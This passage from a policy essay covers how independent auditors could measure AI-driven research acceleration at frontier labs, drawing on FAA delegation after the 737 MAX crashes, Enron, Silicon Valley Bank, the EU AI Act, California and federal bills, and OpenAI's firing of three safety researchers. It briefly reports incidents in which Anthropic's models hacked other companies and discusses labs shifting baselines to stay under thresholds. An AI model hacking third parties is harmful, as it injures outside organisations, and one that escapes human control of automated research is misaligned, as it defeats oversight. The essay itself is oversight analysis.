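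The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves new aircraft designs, has also long had fewer experts than the companies it regulates. It therefore lets some manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. Under an older system, the FAA appointed these delegates individually and they reported to it. In 2009 it allowed Boeing to choose and manage its own delegates. Boeing's group grew to about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw the company had roughly 45.

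Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. In 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had known too little about the system to assess it independently.

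In its 2020 findings, the US House transportation committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegates who responded had felt undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, so the FAA's problem was not only a lack of expertise.

Congress reformed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve delegates individually and assign them advisers from its own staff. Manufacturers may not interfere with the delegates' work, and the FAA must examine a critical new safety feature itself before it can delegate the approval. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's changes had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against delegates. For instance, managers could still affect delegates'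 pay.

An auditor of an AI company will also depend on the company's employees, as METR did at Anthropic. METR's arrangement was less risky than the FAA's because METR made the final judgements itself. If Northgate's own researchers decided which of its agents' contributions were important, they would be judging for an employer that controlled their promotions and bonuses. MCAS also shows why an auditor should hear about later changes. A small edit to Northgate's definition of "important" after the auditor had approved it could change the result a lot.

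### Shares and future jobs

The people best able to judge a lab's research often have money in AI companies, and they may still hold shares after leaving a lab. Anthropic's 2025 buyback covered at most 20% of a person's shares, so someone who sold $2 million at that limit kept $8 million. If an audit finding moved the share price by 5%, their holding would gain or lose $400,000, about as much as a METR researcher earns in a year. Once a company is publicly listed, staff can usually sell their shares after a few months, so an auditor can reasonably require the people it hires to sell.

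Anthropic agrees that its evaluators shouldn't own shares in it. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in its evaluation. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies and discloses conflicts it can't remove. These rules should also cover investments in the company's competitors and large shareholders. Google owns part of Anthropic, for example, so an auditor with a lot of Google stock would have an indirect stake in the result. Small holdings through a broad index fund matter much less, and banning them would exclude almost anyone with a pension.

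An auditor's hope of working for a company is harder to detect than shares in it. Only a few companies train frontier models, and an auditor who understands such training may want to work for one of them later. They might then soften a criticism without discussing a job with anyone. US law makes it a crime for federal officials to work on a matter that affects a company with which they are negotiating employment, but it doesn't cover officials who hope to work there and haven't mentioned it. The METR team member who had turned down an offer from Anthropic was a milder case of this kind of conflict.

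An auditor's contract could ban them from joining the audited company for a year after the work ends. If the auditor's employer paid half of a $400,000 salary during that year, each departure would cost it $200,000. An organisation with METR's commitments could afford that, but the ban could still discourage young researchers, who may not want to give up a year of their careers. A shorter wait for junior staff and a full year for whoever signs the report would probably be a fair compromise.

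## Legal powers, funding and independence

METR studied research speed at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. A lab can refuse to let outsiders study this unless a law or court order makes it open its records. As of early December 2026, the laws that could force disclosure mostly concern model safety, and few of them cover research speed even indirectly.

### What existing laws cover

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator the strongest powers. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, and any further information it needs to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. A company that refuses or gives misleading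 answers can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026.

The AI Act covers research speed only indirectly. Its code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. The Commission could therefore reasonably ask how far a lab's models automate its research. Demanding staffing and compute records for a general study of how much AI speeds up research would be harder, because the Commission would have to explain why it needs them to check compliance. The Act also applies mainly to models on the European market, so a model that a lab uses only for its own research may fall outside it.

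California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summary could mention the acceleration of AI research, but the company writes it, and SB 53 gives nobody the right to inspect the records behind it.

SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that knowingly understated how much AI was accelerating its research might break this rule if its framework had a threshold for research speed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has such a threshold, but the company also has a separate "frontier compliance framework".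 According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that this second document contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, California may not be able to enforce the threshold most relevant to research speed.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it provides | Does it cover research acceleration? |
|---|---|---|---|
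| EU AI Act | In force | Information requests, model evaluations, fines | Indirectly, as a source of systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | In force | Safety frameworks, incident reports, summaries of internal risk | Only where it bears on catastrophic risk |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | A framework for independent verifiers; a register of AI auditors | Not specifically |
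| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Not specifically |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Annual audits | Not specifically |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill before Congress | Audits and transparency reports | Possibly, after a reported rewrite |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | A pledge on controls and outside auditors | No |

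SB 813 and AB 1405 mainly concern the auditors. According to CNBC, one sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations" and the other creates a state registry. The policy nonprofit Fathom proposed such organisations in 2025, as private groups that the government would license to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Licensing can help a lab find a competent auditor but doesn't by itself oblige the lab to admit one.

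New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53. Illinois goes further by requiring annual audits, but not until 2028. If Anthropic's models keep improving at twice their old rate, they will make as much progress in the 13 months before then as they used to make in more than two years. If the auditors check only whether a company follows its safety framework, a company could avoid questions about acceleration by leaving the subject out of its framework.

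### Federal bills and the White House accord

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act includes Fathom's licensed verifiers, and OpenAI supports it.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time of the events. An auditor who arrives in 2028 will need records from 2026 to measure how much research has accelerated since then. Congress could require labs to keep their compute logs, benchmark scores and agent records for several years, even before it decides who may read them.

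The bill may yet cover research speed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, though Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar proposal, which would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

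Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still usually need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate on a bill. President Trump could also veto the bill, and an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in several areas but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

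Anthropic has drafted a bill of its own. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that independent evaluators under the Commerce Department would judge whether a model posed an imminent risk, and that the labs might pay them. Only a federal court could halt the model, and only if the risk was of a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control causing $1 billion in damage or at least 50 deaths or serious injuries. An auditor's finding that research had tripled in speed would not meet that test, since the danger of faster research is mainly in what it leads to later.

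Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says the company's draft bill leaves out some things it wants. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he says the ideas in Amodei's essay on pacing are so new that Anthropic is still working out whether they can become law.

The one-page White House accord of September 2026 encourages AI companies to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but doesn't specify what the auditor may see. Trump called it "morally binding", and a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no fine.

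### Subpoenas

Members of Congress without subpoena power can question companies, but the companies can decline to answer. In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions. They also wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, which only the Republican Speaker could arrange (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Democrats also wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which its models hacked other companies. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, they complained that the company had not released the relevant logs. In a follow-up published by the same office, they called Anthropic's unwillingness to provide the requested information "deeply concerning".

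Democrats gain the power to issue subpoenas when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). After METR published its redacted report in November, thezvi endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. The argument is that the full report already exists, that it may show how close the company is to recursive self-improvement, and that legislators shouldn't have to decide how to respond based on a version that lacks most of the best evidence.

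A committee could obtain the full report much faster than Congress could pass a law. If Anthropic refused, the House could hold it in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which might decline to prosecute. The House could also sue, but that can take years. Companies usually negotiate what they hand over.

A subpoena can compel a company to produce documents and testimony, but it can't make the company run a new experiment, and legislators would need experts to interpret the data. It could also expose the company's methods to competitors, because courts rarely let a company withhold records from Congress just because they contain trade secrets, and members who reveal them in a floor speech are protected from lawsuits. To reduce this risk, a committee could read the report in closed session and let a few technical advisers examine the data in a secure room.

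The committee could also subpoena METR, which presumably has a copy of the report. This would set a bad precedent, because other labs might refuse to let evaluators keep any sensitive records. Getting the report from Anthropic would be better.

The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee of members from both chambers to deal with automated AI research. Such a committee could build expertise and return to the same company every few months. But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take over part of their work.

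Two federal agencies could also demand records. The Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an industry-wide probe of AI labs, can require documents and act against deceptive claims. The Securities and Exchange Commission can investigate false statements to investors, including claims about research speed in share sale documents. Either agency might need to measure acceleration to show that a company had misled someone, although this is not part of its job.

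### Why it matters who pays the auditor

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Auditors became far more honest once the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

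Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their chimneys. The repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives and not just their character. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

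The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. An estimate of research speed is also harder to recheck than a pollution reading. One team could honestly estimate that a lab's research is going 1.4 times as fast as before, and another that it is going twice as fast. The second team should therefore repeat specific steps, such as adding up the compute logs or re-rating a sample of tasks, before the two compare their overall judgements.

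Random assignment would also need more evaluators than currently exist. Only METR and one or two other groups are qualified, so a lab could guess which one would be assigned. A public body could still choose among them, which would remove an evaluator's reason to please a lab in the hope of being rehired.

### The reforms after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen therefore stood to lose more than its audit fee if it upset Enron's managers.

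Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The Act stopped audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers who prepared the accounts, now hires the auditor and sets its pay. The audit firm must replace the partner in charge of the audit every five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers.

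However, each company still pays its own auditor. In about 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the board's staff found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the board deliberately picks many of the riskier ones. Still, the finding suggests that auditors need someone to check them even when they can't sell consulting.

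### Accenture and METR

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator. The two companies also have a joint business group, announced in December 2025. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

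The letter applies much the same principle to AI labs that Congress applied to accountants after Enron. If Accenture published something that damaged Anthropic, it could lose both the evaluation fee and the two companies' joint business. An acceleration audit would be especially awkward, because Accenture would have a reason to prefer whichever number Anthropic preferred. Accenture may still do careful work, and its size helps when few evaluators have enough staff. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture because the work is urgent, and that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

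METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, including from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepts free access to models. If METR's two and a half researchers had each used $600 of AI a day at list prices, like the median researcher at OpenAI, eleven weeks of access would have cost roughly $80,000. That is small for an organisation with $71 million in commitments, but METR could remove doubt about its independence by paying for the access or disclosing the amount.

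METR's dependence on access is the bigger problem. Tom's Guide reports that METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid, but that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. An evaluator that needs an invitation for its next study has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it is unpaid. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence also depends on whether an auditor's business will "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

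Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, worries that evaluators who depend on labs for revenue will start "rubber-stamping stuff". Government licensing would help, because a bad evaluator could lose its licence. But if labs still chose and directly paid their licensed evaluators, the most lenient one would have an advantage. A better system would charge every frontier lab a fee, put the money in one fund, and let a public body choose the auditor. The fee would be about $3 million a year per lab for a team of five auditors.

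### Staff who talk to auditors

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post by Korbak, who writes that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He says that "talking to METR was my job" and that OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing.

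According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In an open letter described in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers say that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They believe they were really fired for advocating for safety.

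OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It also says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives good-faith mistakes. It has not said what the three shared or with whom. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers.

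The public evidence can't settle whether the dismissals were justified. An employee whose job involves talking to an auditor could break a rule about confidential data, and a company could use a minor violation as an excuse to dismiss them. In either case, the dismissals can discourage other staff from talking to auditors. Balesni said some former colleagues were afraid that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Such fear would make an acceleration auditor's work harder, because it relies partly on interviews.

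Existing whistleblower laws give little protection to employees who talk to outside auditors about productivity data. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. An engineer who tells METR that her team's productivity figures are inflated is probably not protected, because METR is a private organisation and a bad statistic isn't a substantial danger. Federal law protects people who report suspected securities fraud to the government, which could help if a company misled investors about its research. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

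The audit contract could fill part of this gap. It could list the subjects that staff may discuss, provide a secure channel for documents, and bar the company from dismissing anyone for answering an auditor's questions in good faith. If the company dismissed one of the auditor's contacts during the audit or in the following year, it would have to give written reasons to an independent reviewer. The reviewer could keep the details private but publish whether it found the reasons valid. This review would also protect the company if it had dismissed someone over a real leak.

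### What bank examiners can do

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. US regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks all year. The examiners attend meetings, read internal reports and question the people who manage the bank's risks. Some of this resembles what METR does at Anthropic, but bank examiners have legal powers.

| | Resident bank examiners | METR's embedded team at Anthropic |
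|---|---|---|
| Why they can enter | The law requires the bank to admit them | Anthropic invited them |
| Who chooses them | The regulator | Anthropic |
| What they can see | All the bank's affairs | About as much as Anthropic's risk staff, with some exclusions |
| If someone obstructs them | Possible criminal charges | Possible breach of contract |
| Who pays | Mostly the regulator, often from fees on banks | METR |
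| After a bad finding | Orders, fines, limits on growth | A report, with possible redactions |

The last row matters most for research speed. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its existing size until it fixed serious problems in its management. The limit lasted seven years. No US regulator now has similar power over AI companies, but one that did could stop a lab from starting a larger training run until the lab showed that people could still follow and control its automated research.

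In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools to back them up. Currently, even after an excellent audit of its research speed, Anthropic would interpret its own threshold and decide how to respond.

One advantage of invited evaluators over bank examiners is that other researchers can criticise their work. METR, for example, can publish its conclusions and say if the company hid evidence. Bank examination reports are normally secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the examiner missed something or was too lenient.

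### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 although its supervisors had known about many of its weaknesses. The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose, the bonds lost value. Customers withdrew over $40 billion in a single day and were set to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

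The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed problems with how it managed interest-rate risk, but they didn't issue a formal finding until November 2022. They started preparing an enforcement agreement in August 2022 and still hadn't finished it when the bank collapsed seven months later.

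When the bank's risk model showed that the bank had exceeded one of its own limits, managers had also changed the model to assume that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer, which made the risk look smaller. An AI company close to a threshold for research speed could similarly make its gains look smaller by choosing a faster earlier period as its baseline. The new baseline might be better, but an auditor should ask why the company changed it when it did.

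Delays like these would be worse at a lab whose research is speeding up, so the regulator and the lab should agree in advance on what each result would trigger. For example, an estimate above 1.5 could trigger quarterly audits, and an estimate above 2 could require the lab to present new safeguards within 30 days or delay its next large training run. Because such estimates are uncertain, they should also agree on whether the central figure or the edge of the range must cross the threshold.

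### The case for voluntary access

Voluntary access can start much sooner than a legal regime. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and more than five years passed before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. METR, which had voluntary access to Anthropic, finished collecting data for its estimate in eleven weeks. In a post on X reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish says Anthropic began the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

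People may also speak more openly when they take part voluntarily. Anthropic gave METR frequent access to the two employees who knew most about measuring acceleration. Under a legal order, the company's lawyers would probably have reviewed each answer, and staff would have had little reason to mention useful data that the order didn't request. Bank examiners often get frank answers despite having legal powers, but they also rely on long relationships and strict confidentiality.

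Voluntary projects can also adapt more easily. METR's view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as new data arrived, and it could follow up with different questions. A law written in 2024 that listed the required metrics would probably have missed spending on agents. Freedman thinks companies will find it "really difficult" to settle the terms with evaluators without government, but considers the practice worthwhile in the meantime.

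When access is voluntary, a company can stop cooperating at any time. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. Anthropic had cooperated with the institute before and was letting METR study its research at the time, so even a fairly open company may refuse a particular auditor. Companies also choose their own reviewers, so a lab with something to hide could invite a friendly evaluator or limit the study to a harmless subject.

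A law could keep most of the benefits of voluntary access by intervening only when a lab doesn't arrange a good enough audit. Every frontier lab would have to keep its research records and admit an approved evaluator at least once a year, but the lab and the evaluator could agree on the methods. If they failed to agree within, say, 60 days, the regulator would appoint an evaluator and set the terms. Most labs would probably prefer to reach an agreement, and METR would have much more leverage the next time a company wanted to redact most of its evidence.
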